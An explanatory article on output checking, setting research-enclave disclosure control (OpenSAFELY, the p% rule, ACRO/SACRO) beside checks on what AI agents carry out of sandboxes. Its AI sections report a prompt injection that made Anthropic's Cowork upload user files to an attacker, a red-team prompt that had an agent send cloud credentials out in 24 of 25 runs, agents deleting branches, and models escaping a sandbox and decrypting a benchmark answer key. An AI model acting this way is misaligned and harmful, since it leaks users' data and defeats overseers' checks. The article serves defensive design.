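# Output checking for what AI agents carry out of sandboxed environments

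## What is output checking, and what do AI agents take out of a sandbox?

Output checking means inspecting material before it leaves a secure computing environment and deciding whether to release, change or refuse it. Statistical offices and health-data services developed the practice for researchers who analyse confidential records. AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task by running commands and using software tools. They now also work in closed environments and send material out of them, so a person or a program has to decide what to let out.

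A researcher who has analysed general-practice records through OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on NHS patient data, may want a table for a journal article. According to OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs*, the table should be a plain data file of at most 5,000 rows and 16 megabytes. The researcher must describe the variables, give the number of people behind each output, list the protective measures already applied, and identify any other tables that could reveal information when combined with this one. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind the platform, at least two trained people then check the file by hand. Only what they approve moves to an outside server.

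A coding agent, such as GitHub's Copilot agent, might fix a bug in a company's software. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the Copilot agent runs with firewalled internet access and can write only to its own branches, which are separate lines of work whose names begin with a fixed prefix. The fix leaves the sandbox as a draft pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the project. When the agent asks for a review, GitHub tells the user who assigned the task to check the pull request thoroughly before merging. If the project requires an approval, that user's approval does not count, so another reviewer has to approve the change.

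A person reviews both exports before they leave. The OpenSAFELY checkers look only for information about individual patients, in a short list of file types, while the code reviewer has to consider whether a change might contain a password, copy something confidential to a public place, or break the system that runs it.

### Enclaves, sandboxes and airlocks

A research enclave is a secure computing environment where approved people analyse confidential data that they may not remove. It is also called a research data centre, trusted research environment or secure processing environment. According to *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a study for the EU's statistical office Eurostat, these environments typically let analysts view, manipulate and model the data freely but block the internet, uploads, downloads and sharing. At Eurostat's own centre, researchers travelled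 to Luxembourg, produced results on the spot and told the manager which ones they wanted released. The manager then released or rejected them. OpenSAFELY is stricter because researchers have no direct access to the real records. They write their code against dummy data, and the platform runs it on the real records.

An airlock is the holding area where exports wait to be checked. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the perspective of the assessment changes there. Inside the enclave, the operator knows who has access and what tools they have. But the checker has to consider what recipients could do with an output once it leaves, and anyone could receive a published table.

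A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an AI agent runs with limited access to the outside. Developers use it to limit how much damage an agent could do, which Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls the "blast radius". Unlike an enclave, which exists because the data inside are sensitive, a sandbox may hold nothing secret. It can still protect secrets, most simply by keeping them out. In Anthropic's desktop agent, for example, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so code running inside can't steal them.

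The boundary of a sandbox is less clear than that of an enclave. In Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model runs outside the sandbox and the software sends the model's commands in. Anthropic also moved the control loop of its desktop agent outside the virtual machine, because the whole product had become unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. In designs like these, anything a command returns to the model has already left the sandbox, and a filter on the sandbox's network connection would miss a message that the model writes directly to its user.

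### The Five Safes

Enclaves do not rely on output checking alone. Most describe their protection through the Five Safes, a framework that dates from 2003 and owes its name to the data lab at Statistics New Zealand. *The Five Safes* sets it out as five questions:

- Safe people: can the data service trust the users to handle the data properly?
- Safe projects: is this use of the data lawful, ethical and sensible?
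- Safe settings: does the facility limit unauthorised use and mistakes?
- Safe data: how far could the data themselves identify someone?
- Safe outputs: do the results give away anything confidential?

*Using the Five Safes* says that the combination of the five matters, so a system doesn't have to score well on all of them. When a file is published openly, its owner can't control the people, projects or settings, so all the protection has to come from fully anonymising the data. An enclave can hold highly detailed records because its other controls are strong. Files that researchers download under licence fall between the two. Researchers are sometimes careless or forgetful, so data owners remove a good deal of detail from these files, though less than from a public file.

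Output checking is the last of these layers, and its designers assumed that the others would be in place. Green, Ritchie and Smith consider the basic risk in research outputs very low because the people exporting them are trained, mostly want statistics that reveal little about anyone, and can go to jail for a breach. The check is there to catch the remaining accidents, but it still takes a lot of staff time. DARE UK's *SACRO*, a project to automate part of the work, describes two expert staff per output as typical and as a bottleneck for researchers. SATRE, a reference model for running such environments, adds a record, made at release, of what left, when, and who authorised it.

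An agent's sandbox corresponds to the safe setting, and its assigned task roughly corresponds to a project. There is no equivalent of a trained person who risks losing a career or getting a criminal record, so the check at the exit must provide more of the protection.

### Where data may go and what is in them

A destination rule sets where data may go. It is usually an allowlist, which names the internet addresses the sandbox may contact while a firewall blocks the rest. On GitHub, an administrator can allow a whole domain and its subdomains, or a single address and the paths beneath it. GitHub says it restricts access because unexpected behaviour by the agent, or malicious instructions, could leak code or other sensitive information. It also warns that its firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its command-line tool, and that a sophisticated attack may get around it.

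A content check examines the export itself, while a network filter checks the address it is being sent to. A flaw that an outside party reported in Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, shows why the difference matters. Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own API because the product cannot run without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was on the list.

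Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because the agent can do whatever a permitted domain lets its users do. The fix was a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. This restricts destinations by account as well as by domain, but the proxy still doesn't assess the files.

Content checks also have a weakness, because language is ambiguous. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats content filters as a last line of defence, useful mainly on structured fields. One of its preventive controls has the agent write a data-processing script instead of handling the data itself. A special interpreter then runs the script, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks flows to unauthorised destinations.

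A content check also has to take the destination into account. Brännvall and colleagues would judge an output going to a known recipient working under comparable controls differently from one that anyone may obtain. For example, a table that is safe to give to a partner enclave can be unsafe to post on a website.

### What an agent exports

Even in enclaves, it is hard to list everything that might be exported. Mol (2009) wrote in *Guidelines for the checking of output in Research Data Centres* that the output "can be anything", and repeated an expert's comparison to designing cages for a zoo without knowing which animals will live there. Enclaves address this partly by restricting the kinds of output they accept. Agents produce a wider range of outputs, and much of their usefulness depends on that range.

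| Export | Examples | What makes it hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Results and documents | Tables, figures, reports, logs | They may reveal more in combination with earlier outputs; logs pick up stray data |
| Code | Pull requests, scripts, configuration files | It does something when somebody runs it |
| Trained models and datasets | Files of model weights, synthetic records | They can retain details of the original data and are too large to read |
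| Messages | Answers to a user, comments, instructions to another agent | Free text can convey a fact without repeating any protected value |
| Requests to outside services | Uploads, database changes, deployment commands | They take effect on arrival |

The file type of a trained model is a poor guide to the risk of releasing it. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In a simple regression they amount to summary statistics, but a large model has room to retain individual training records. According to Brännvall and colleagues, a model may therefore lie anywhere between an aggregate result and a copy of the data. The risk also depends on the form of release. A provider that keeps the weights and answers queries can shut the service down later, but nobody can withdraw a file of weights once others have copied it.

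Requests to outside services fit the enclave pattern least. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that wanted to share a script for debugging and wrote a command to post it on GitHub's public snippet service. To the agent, this was a step in the task rather than a separate handover of output. Even a request to fetch a page can export data, because the address can contain a password. A table can wait in an airlock for days, but a request like this has to be held for a decision in the middle of the task, before it is sent.

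### What there is to protect

Output checking in enclaves protects the people in the data. Green, Ritchie and Smith are concerned about a table that lets a reader learn that a person with unusual characteristics has a rare illness. According to Mol, the statistical office is concerned only with an output's disclosure risk, while the researcher is responsible for its quality.

An agent may handle personal data too, but its sandbox often contains or can reach other valuable things. Credentials are the most obvious example. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to a shared computing cluster. In an exercise at the company, a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into the coding agent. The prompt's set-up steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an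 outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Source code and business documents can be trade secrets. Model weights need protection because they may expose people in the training data and may also be their developer's most valuable asset.

Some exports reveal nothing but can damage the system that receives them. The same incident log records agents that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and that tried to restructure a live database. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), an experiment on controls for agents that use business tools, counted three failures separately: protected data reaching the agent's working context, an exact protected value appearing in its final answer, and a forbidden change to a backend system. Each needs a different control. The experiment also used AI judges to look for answers that give away a protected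 fact without quoting it, as a count of rows can do. Statistical disclosure rules help with such leaks, but not with deciding whether a database command is safe to run.

### Two errors and four kinds of exporter

A checker can err by letting a harmful export out (a false release) or by refusing a harmless one (a false block). Mol called these confidentiality errors and inefficiency errors, while engineers who build automatic checkers call them false negatives and false positives. Reducing one tends to increase the other. For example, if an enclave sets the minimum number of people per table cell too high, researchers have to merge the groups they wanted to compare.

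False blocks have different consequences in the two settings. A researcher whose table is refused may lose a finding. An agent under Anthropic's system is told why its export was refused and looks for another way, so a false block usually means only one retry, though the checker must judge each retry as a new export. In either setting, a false release often can't be undone.

Harmful exports also have different causes, so it helps to separate four kinds of exporter. A mistaken exporter has the facts wrong. For example, a researcher overlooks that one large company accounts for most of a total, or an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. A careless exporter does not stop to ask whether the export is allowed. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a manual for data services, warns of researchers who lack focus and of a few who will not or cannot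 follow the guidelines. The closest equivalent among agents is what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, such as using a credential that the agent happened to find. The match is imperfect because the agent's fault is trying too hard rather than too little.

A manipulated exporter acts on text that an attacker has planted in its inputs. This attack is called prompt injection, and the Cowork upload was an example. Enclaves have had little reason to prepare for it because their users are human researchers, who don't follow instructions planted in a patient's notes.

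A deceptive exporter deliberately hides something or lies to get it out. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, though it tests every release for this. Two months later it described Claude models that had escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and one that had recognised the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic presents these as unexpected routes to an assigned goal. They are not clear cases of deceit, but carelessness does not describe them well either.

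The evidence a checker can use depends on the kind of exporter. The 2024 manual by Green and colleagues assumes that researchers do not falsify outputs, hide information in files or lie when they request an exception, and it rates the evidence for all three assumptions as good. OpenSAFELY can therefore ask researchers to name the related tables themselves. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026), on agents that do computational research, instead treats the agent's transcript, narrative and report of having finished as untrusted. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what its automatic checker reads, so that the agent cannot talk the checker into a bad decision. When the exporter cannot be assumed honest, the checker has to work from the export itself, the user's instructions, and records the agent could not rewrite.

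## How do people check outputs in a research enclave?

Checkers in a research enclave first compare the researcher's description of the files with what the files contain. They then test whether a reader could learn something about a particular person or firm. The tests are mostly simple arithmetic, but checkers use judgement when a number fails a test and looks harmless, or passes and still reveals something about a person or firm.

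### One request, from submission to release

On OpenSAFELY, the researcher does the first round of checking. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* requires them to remove every count of seven or fewer and round the rest, including the counts behind any percentages or odds ratios. They then choose the files they need in Airlock, the platform's release software, and submit them with the required explanations. Submission locks the request. OpenSAFELY's *Workflow and permissions* says the researcher can change a file only after the checkers return the request, and a changed file loses its earlier reviews, so nobody can swap in a new version under an old approval.

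The two checkers work independently of each other. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), they are experienced data scientists who have taken formal training and passed an exam. They see the same outputs as the researcher but have no direct access to the patient records. Each checker gives every file one of three grades:

- Approve: the file is safe to release.
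- Approve subject to change: OpenSAFELY releases this type of output, but the researcher must fix a disclosure problem first.
- Reject: OpenSAFELY does not release this type of output. An example is data on individual GP practices that falls outside the platform's policy on study results.

Airlock now gives checkers a simpler choice, which is to approve a file or to request changes and say why, according to OpenSAFELY's *Review a request*. Only a whole request can be rejected, and nobody can undo a rejection. The two checkers see each other's comments once both have submitted their reviews, and they settle any disagreement by discussion. If a file needs changes, the request goes back to the researcher and the process repeats. Once all the files are approved, a checker releases them to a website where the researcher's collaborators can see them. Publication also needs NHS England's approval,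 according to the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025).

Most checks are quick. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) covers 447 requests made between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files each. The checkers answered 49% of requests within two days and 91% within seven. They also logged their checking time for 75 requests, of which about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than thirty.

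The reasons for rejection show that checkers depend heavily on the researcher. OpenSAFELY estimates that unrounded counts account for about 30% of rejections and poorly hidden low counts for about 20%. Most of the other rejected outputs could not be checked properly because the researcher gave too little explanation (about 25% of rejections), left out the underlying data (10%), or used a file type that the platform does not support (10%).

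In Northern Ireland, the Honest Broker Service's *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026) leave less room for discussion. The service, which checks research on health and social care records, rejects any output that breaks a rule or that its staff can't easily understand. It allows up to 20 working days to check most final outputs and five for a conference abstract. Graphs must be plain images with no data attached, and the researcher must supply the counts behind them. If staff find hidden material, such as a concealed spreadsheet tab or text in the same colour as its background, they investigate it as a possible breach. Anyone who hides data deliberately faces sanctions, which may extend to their institution.

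The service accepts spreadsheets, images, documents, code and log files. It refuses all Markdown (text) and JSON (structured data) files, whatever they seem to contain, because its staff cannot check them fully. AI agents routinely write both, so an enclave with these rules would reject much of their output.

### Tests for a single output

The simplest test is a threshold, the minimum number of people or firms that a statistic must cover. If a total covers only two firms, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's, so the minimum has to be at least three. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) calls three the only value with a clear statistical justification. Most organisations choose five or ten, to leave a margin for error and to protect against differencing, in which someone learns a protected value by comparing two outputs. The Honest Broker Service,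 for example, requires ten.

Statistical models have a similar threshold, usually ten residual degrees of freedom. This means, roughly, that there must be at least ten more observations than coefficients in the model. A model with as many coefficients as observations can fit the data exactly, so publishing it may amount to publishing the data.

A table can fail a check because of numbers a reader can work out from it, even if the numbers it prints would pass. Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, give the invented example of a table covering 20 men with diabetes, 90% of whom lack a certain genetic marker. No small number appears in the table, but a reader can calculate that two of the men have the marker.

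A total can also reveal one member's value even when the group meets the minimum size. Suppose six firms in a local industry have turnovers, in millions of pounds, of 800, 150, 20, 15, 10 and 5. A table that shows only their total, 1,000, and the number of firms satisfies a threshold of five. But the second-largest firm can subtract its own 150 and work out that the largest firm's turnover is at most 850, which is only 50 above the actual figure.

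Statisticians call this problem dominance, and the p% rule measures it. Rank the contributions from the largest, x₁, to the smallest, x_N. In the version that Green and colleagues give in their Eurostat study, there is no dominance if

x₃ + x₄ + … + x_N ≥ (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the second-largest firm's error when it estimates the largest firm's turnover in this way. Here the error is 50, or 6.25% of the largest firm's turnover of 800. At p = 10 it must be at least 80, so the cell fails, though it would pass at p = 5. The researcher could repair the cell by adding a few small firms with a combined turnover of at least 30. An alternative, the N,K rule, requires the largest N contributors to make up less than K% of the total. The two largest firms here account for 95%, so the cell would also fail with N = 2 and K = 90.

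A checker who sees only the total and the number of firms can't detect dominance, because the calculation needs the individual values. Green and colleagues say researchers often ignore it. Safe Researcher Training (2025), a UK course for users of confidential data, teaches that dominance is rare and that a large number of observations is the best protection. Ritchie adds that an attacker would need to know a great deal to exploit it. That is reassuring for household incomes but less so for firms in a small industry, whose competitors already know a great deal about them.

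Class disclosure occurs when everyone in a group, or no one, has some characteristic. It can happen without a small number or a dominant member. In another of Alves and Ritchie's invented tables, all 20 men with diabetes have a body mass index above 25, so anyone who knows that a certain man is in the data and has diabetes can infer that he is overweight. A maximum is similar because it shows that nobody in the group exceeds it. Safe Researcher Training teaches researchers to assume that maxima and minima are a problem.

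If an enclave banned every 0% and 100%, it would block some harmless results. Nobody received a COVID-19 vaccine in 2018, and no one would expect a 16-year-old to have a degree. The Honest Broker Service allows these structural zeros and no others. Researchers can also get round a ban by rewording. Green and colleagues point out that a checker would stop a statement that none of a group went to college, but might miss the same fact in a statement that 37% left school with no qualifications and 63% gained school qualifications but nothing higher.

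Thresholds and dominance rules do little to hinder research, because large groups without extreme outliers usually produce statistics that are both better and safer. Preventing class disclosure, however, can block important findings. For example, the finding that nobody in a former mining community earns more than €20,000 a year is important because it reveals something about everyone who lives there.

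An output that fails a test may still be released. Ritchie recommends that checkers presume an output safe and then look for a plausible chain of events that would lead to a disclosure, rather than make researchers rule out every conceivable risk, which nobody can do. His example is a scatter plot of hourly wages by age in which one 45-year-old earns far more than the rest. The plot might expose that person if all the data came from one company and everybody knew who its highest earner was, but a checker can easily find out whether that is so. It might also expose the person if they had told a friend to look for them in the results, but Ritchie considers this too unlikely to justify a refusal.

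Some small numbers are harmless but seem to identify someone. Ritchie imagines a street survey in Cardiff that finds only one supporter of independence among people who don't speak Welsh. A reader might think they know who it is, and the data owner would have to answer any complaint even if the guess were wrong.

### Safe and unsafe statistics

Checkers can avoid much of this work by looking at the mathematical form of a statistic. Means, counts and maxima are "unsafe" because their form allows them to reveal a value, so a checker has to assess each one. A "safe" statistic carries no meaningful risk, whatever data it describes. *Towards a comprehensive theory and practice of output SDC* (Derrick, Green and colleagues, 2023) classes a statistic as safe if the answer to three questions is no. Does the statistic pose a risk when numbers are low or values extreme? Does comparing it with the same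 statistic for one more person reveal anything? Does it carry any other reasonable risk of its own?

Regression coefficients, which estimate how one variable changes with another, are the standard example of an output that is usually safe to release. Each coefficient combines many observations, so a reader ordinarily can't work out one person's value from it. One exception is a regression of income on a single yes-or-no variable, such as whether someone has a degree. The intercept is one group's mean income and the coefficient is the gap between the two groups' means, so together they give the same information as a table of both means. To guard against this, the Honest Broker Service requires researchers to remove the intercept or supply the group counts.

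Ritchie still classifies regression as safe. He writes that a genuine researcher would have to be "both extraordinarily incompetent and energetic" to break its conditions, and that even a regression that amounts to a table is dangerous only if one group contains a single person. He also excludes examples contrived to make a safe statistic leak. The "safe" label therefore applies to honest use and offers no protection against an exporter who contrives such an example.

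Sorting statistics into two kinds still left checkers with long lists of individual cases. In 2023 the SACRO project grouped statistics into "statbarns", whose members share a mathematical form, risks and remedies. Pie charts and histograms, for instance, go with frequency tables because all three show counts. A checker who meets an unfamiliar statistic usually only has to decide which statbarn it belongs in.

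| Statbarn | Example | Class | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Tables of counts | Unsafe | Low counts, class disclosure, differencing |
| Linear aggregations | Means and totals | Unsafe | Low counts, differencing, dominance |
| Extreme values | Maxima and minima | Unsafe | Class disclosure |
| Calculated ratios | Odds ratios | Unsafe | Whether published totals let a reader rebuild the table behind the ratio |
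| Correlation coefficients | Regression coefficients | Safe | Enough degrees of freedom, and no table in disguise |
| Hypothesis tests | t-statistics | Safe | Enough degrees of freedom |

Ritchie's guide sorts 110 statistics into 14 classes called statbarns. Hypothesis tests and correlation coefficients account for 77 of the statistics, so a large part of what researchers produce needs little attention. The scheme is young, and the guide marks seven of the classes as provisional and two as unknown. The scheme's developers first grouped maxima and minima with medians, then moved maxima and minima to their own class within months because of the risk of class disclosure. By July 2025, 12 of the 14 classes had full descriptions, according to *Quantitative Data*, a guide to output checking.

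### Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens

An enclave also has to decide who should check which requests. Alves and Ritchie borrow a scheme from manufacturing that sorts requests into types by how predictable they are and how much skill they need. The percentages they give for these types are based on personal experience rather than a count. Ritchie's later guide puts the first three types at 90%, 9% and 1% of requests.

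| Type | Share of requests | What the checker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 80–90% | Applies a fixed rule | A simple table with every count above the threshold |
| Repeater | 10–20% | Judges the output in context | A plot with outliers, or a table that needs an exception |
| Stranger | 1–2% | Assesses something new and writes a rule for it | A statistic that the team has never seen |
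| Alien | No estimate | Asks whether the enclave should release such things at all | Individual records, interview quotes, video |

An output's type depends partly on what the researcher asks for. A table with counts below the threshold is a runner if the researcher doesn't ask for an exception, because the checker just refuses it. If the researcher does ask for one, the table becomes a repeater and somebody has to think about it. Researchers who know this can avoid delays by submitting mostly runners.

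A type of output should count as a stranger only the first time a team sees it. For example, when a team sees its first heat map, an experienced checker decides whether to release it and how to treat future ones. Alves and Ritchie would make heat maps runners and box plots repeaters. The scheme saves effort because researchers keep requesting the same few kinds of output. Much of what an AI agent sends out, such as a message or a deployment command, would be an alien in an enclave, so a team that adopted the scheme for agents would have to write most of the rules first.

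### Rules or principles

Some enclaves use a rules-based system, in which the checker refuses any output that breaks a rule. Others use a principles-based system, which treats the rules as guidelines and lets the researcher argue for an exception. The researcher has to show that the output discloses nothing, that the detail matters to their work, and that they seldom make such requests. The checker makes the final decision, and can also refuse an output that meets every rule, perhaps because the data are very sensitive and the patients are easy to identify.

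According to *Quantitative Data*, all the major secure environments for social science and public health in the UK are principles-based, except Northern Ireland's. OpenSAFELY is principles-based. The Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) says this approach makes reviews slower and requires specialist training for checkers, but gives researchers valuable flexibility.

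Alves and Ritchie argue that a hard rule needs a high threshold to protect confidentiality but a low one to let useful results through. If exceptions are allowed, the threshold can stay high, often at ten, because a researcher with a good case can still ask for one. Checkers then spend their time on the disputed results that matter most. Alves and Ritchie don't think more elaborate rules solve the problem. They cite Ritchie's earlier attempt to cover special cases, which turned a clear 17-word threshold rule into a 47-word rule that needed a specialist to interpret it.

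Rules also have the advantage of being consistent and easy to explain to the organisations that supply the data, and they can be applied by software or by staff with little statistical training. Statistics Norway's online service, microdata.no, makes every decision automatically and starts from a minimum of 1,000 observations for a table, yet its users like it because they get an answer at once. LISSY, a service for research on income and wealth data, applies strict rules by computer but can send a doubtful job to a person. It handled 73,000 job requests in 2018 with a small staff.

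Most enclaves that call themselves rules-based still make informal exceptions. Alves and Ritchie think this combines the faults of both systems because researchers can't predict what will pass, and every checker may need the skill to judge exceptions, even though official policy is that they don't.

The evidence on cost is thin, and the authors say methodological problems limit any comparison. Their claim that the UK's Office for National Statistics released more outputs at lower cost than similar European facilities rests on conversations and presentations from around 2010. They know of only one peer-reviewed article on the choice between the systems, which Ritchie also co-wrote. Their argument about the two jobs of a rule holds without the cost figures, but it assumes that researchers argue honestly and don't ask often. An AI agent could easily write a plausible case for every file that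 failed, and reviewing those cases would soon take up all of the checkers' time.

### Advice on running the process

The 2024 manual by Green and colleagues collects advice on organising output checking. It draws partly on a retreat where 20 people from 15 organisations discussed their practice, so much of the advice is opinion based on experience. Green and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little agreement on what a service should measure.

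Some enclaves don't check every output. When Green and colleagues reviewed European practice for Eurostat in 2020, the European Central Bank and Sweden's statistical office trusted researchers to release their own results. Denmark's statistical office checked all outputs from inexperienced researchers and a random selection from the rest. The later manual allows random checks where resources are very tight, though nobody knows how effective they are.

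For services that do check, the manual recommends asking for statistics instead of whole papers. A paper supplies context, and its author has probably kept the figures to a minimum. But checkers have to read all the text and may still not find the unweighted counts they need. Submitting only the statistics avoids that but leads to more requests, because a researcher may want one version of a table for a talk and another for an article. Slightly different versions also create a risk of differencing.

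A very short list of permitted file formats would suit checkers but restrict researchers, so Green and colleagues suggest agreeing on a fairly large set that covers most research and is still easy to check. They advise against unrestricted log files, in which statistical software records commands and results together, because the results a researcher wants get lost among the others. Researchers should submit their code separately from a clean log that contains only the required results. Notebooks raise the same difficulty because they insert results into the code that produced them. One data service accepts notebooks only as code, without results, and requires that the code run and produce the outputs the researcher has requested.

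The manual calls for two checkers per output, working in sequence, so the second sees only what the first has passed. This saves time, but the manual warns that it could make the second checker overconfident. OpenSAFELY has its checkers work independently instead. For code, one checker is enough according to the manual. That is reasonable when the checker only has to look for confidential data in a script, but less so for a coding agent's pull request.

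According to the manual, training researchers makes output checking work significantly better. Interactive sessions are the best way to win their cooperation, though written material may be enough to teach the disclosure rules. Checkers also train researchers when they explain a refusal clearly enough to prevent the next one. If a researcher keeps submitting bad outputs or refuses to learn, the service can withdraw access until they retrain. Checkers also need to unlearn the habit of protecting outputs more than necessary, which they may have an incentive to do.

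Many services also say they check whether an output falls within the scope of the approved project. Green and colleagues advise against doing this routinely. They found evidence of only two breaches, both in subject areas obviously different from the approved project's, and doubt that a checker could identify a subtler one. In a project on low pay, for example, a researcher could defend almost any table on training, commuting or housing. They would still ask about scope on the request form, because the question may make some researchers think again, and would review outputs periodically if there were signs of a real problem. Scope deserves more weight for an AI agent, because an export unrelated to its assigned task may be the first sign that an attacker has manipulated it.

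## How much of the checking can software do?

Software can already run most of the numerical tests that human checkers use, and it runs some of them better than people if it has the underlying data. It is much worse at judging whether a result that fails a test would reveal anything. It also has trouble detecting when two tables that are harmless separately could do harm if combined. SACRO, the main British tool, therefore produces recommendations for human checkers, who make the decision.

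### Where an automatic check can sit

In a 2020 study for Eurostat, Green and colleagues compared the points at which an automatic check could run. The software has different information at each point.

| Where the check runs | What it can use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On the finished output | The file and the researcher's description of it | Someone has to tell the software what each number means |
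| By running the output against the data again | The output and the original records | It adds a step, and existing tools cover few kinds of output |
| Inside the analysis, as it produces each statistic | The command, the records and the result | It works only for commands the software recognises |

Almost all enclaves check finished outputs, and people do this well because they can recognise a table at a glance. A program can't identify which numbers are counts or detect a missing category unless the enclave dictates how researchers name and lay out everything, or researchers describe each statistic precisely enough for a computer. Green and colleagues judged that this would take more time than the automatic check saved. Less demanding rules about layout are still useful. At a 2023 workshop, described in UK TRE Community's *Streamlining manual output checking*, enclave staff recommended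 a set template because it helps both people and software.

Even a perfect description can't supply information that the output lacks, such as the individual values that a dominance test needs. The researcher can attach evidence that no firm dominates, but the checker then has to trust it.

Checking the output against the original data solves this problem. Statistics Denmark, for example, requires researchers to run their tables through a program called tau-Argus before they approve their own releases. Green and colleagues think the program's risk score offsets researchers' tendency to favour release. But the program is hard to set up, and such tools mostly test tables for low counts and dominance.

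A stricter form of this idea is recomputation, in which someone other than the exporter reruns the declared code on the declared data and compares the result with the original output. Green and colleagues mention a French service, CASC, that reruns results for researchers and journals to confirm they are valid. Recomputation can expose a table that someone altered after the analysis, but it can't show that the table is safe to release, because a script that copies out patient records will produce the same records every time.

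A check that runs inside the analysis can use the underlying records when the statistic is computed, and it can warn the researcher at once. It can run on every result or only on those the researcher selects. Researchers produce far more results than they want to release, so checking only the selected ones saves a lot of work. The statistical office for Berlin-Brandenburg chose to check everything. Its researchers write ordinary code for the statistics package Stata, and a search-and-replace program swaps the usual commands for versions with checks built in.

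### ACRO and SACRO, step by step

Green and colleagues then built a Stata prototype called ACRO, short for Automatic Checking of Research Outputs. The 2023 SACRO project rebuilt it in Python, added versions for R and Stata, and gave checkers a program for viewing the results. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, by Preen, Albashir and colleagues, explains how the toolkit works.

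The enclave's staff first set the limits in a settings file. By default, each table cell needs at least ten records and each statistical model at least ten residual degrees of freedom. The p% rule uses 10%, and the two largest contributors must make up less than 90% of a total.

The researcher then writes an ordinary command with "acro" in front of it. In Python, for example, "acro.crosstab" replaces "pandas.crosstab" and takes the same arguments. ACRO intercepts the command, runs the analysis and chooses tests to suit the class of statistic. It treats a histogram as a table of counts, and it checks a regression's degrees of freedom. It tests an average for low counts and dominance, and never allows the maximum or minimum of a subgroup.

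One of Preen and colleagues' examples is a table of average grant income for six years and four types of grant. For each test, ACRO builds another table of the same shape. In the threshold test this table holds the number of records behind each average, and ACRO marks every cell where the number is below ten. It does the same for the two dominance tests, then shows the researcher which cells failed and why. The first two years look like this, in millions, if the researcher has asked ACRO to blank out the failures:

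| Year | Type G | Type N | Type R | Type R/G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9.92 | Blank: fails p% rule | 8.40 | Blank: too few records, fails both dominance tests |
| 2011 | 8.50 | 0.12 | 7.72 | Blank: too few records |

The type N cell for 2010 shows the advantage of checking inside the analysis. It has enough records to pass the threshold, so a checker who saw only the average and the count would probably have released it. ACRO had access to the individual values and blanked the cell because a few large ones dominated. In the full table, seven of the 24 cells fail at least one test.

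Blanking is optional and off by default. In a table with totals, a reader could recover a blanked cell by subtracting the visible cells from the total. ACRO prevents this by removing the records behind the blanked cells before it calculates the totals, so the totals no longer cover all the data.

If an output fails, the researcher can redesign it, drop it or request an exception and give a reason. ACRO records the reason, which was "Trust me, I'm a professor!" in Preen and colleagues' demonstration, and leaves a human checker to judge it. When the researcher finishes, ACRO prompts them for a reason for any failed output that still lacks one. It then saves the outputs with a report and, for each file, a checksum (a short code calculated from the file's contents). The checksum can be used to detect later changes to the file, unless whoever changed it could also replace the checksum.

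The checker opens everything in the viewer, which OpenSAFELY designed. The viewer marks failed cells in red and shows which test each one failed, along with the researcher's comments and code. The checker approves or rejects each output and can overrule ACRO in either direction. Researchers can also submit files that ACRO can't assess, such as an unusual kind of plot, which the checker reviews by hand. A "pass" from ACRO means only that the output met a minimum set of tests, and Preen and colleagues state explicitly that it does not certify the output as safe.

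Software also applies exactly the formula it is given, which may not be the one the enclave intended. The p% rule in the Eurostat study leaves out the two largest contributors and adds up the rest, but Preen and colleagues describe a version that leaves out three. For the six firms in the earlier example, the remainder is £50 million under the first version and £30 million under the second. At p = 5, the remainder must be at least 5% of the largest firm's £800 million turnover, or £40 million, so the total passes only the first version.

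### What the trials measured

The 2023 trials mostly measured whether people could install the software and liked using it. DARE UK's technical report on SACRO lists three tests: whether researchers would accept the tool, whether checkers would accept it, and whether secure environments could install it. OpenSAFELY and four Scottish enclaves took part. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, the project's final report by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, says that feedback on the viewer came more from live demonstrations than from hands-on use, because getting new software into an enclave is complicated.

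Staff at one of the Scottish enclaves, the Grampian Data Safe Haven, tested SACRO's accuracy by running it on code and files from past projects and comparing the results with human checking. They reported that it "met the accuracy of a human output checker", but the report doesn't give the number of outputs or the errors made by the software or the human checkers. A comparison with past human decisions also can't reveal disclosures that both the person and the software missed.

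Smith and colleagues also give no figure for time saved, although delay was a main reason for the project and clearance could take more than ten days at busy enclaves. For later, they proposed measuring the number of researchers using SACRO, the number of requests processed, and users' opinions of the service. None of these would count missed disclosures. DARE UK's *Evaluation of Automated Output Checking and AI Model Risk Assessment* (October 2023) proposed a group to evaluate the alternatives, so that enclaves could choose between them.

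Eurostat has since built the Stata prototype into its remote access system, and Preen and colleagues name Public Health Scotland and the SAIL Databank in Wales among the organisations deploying SACRO.

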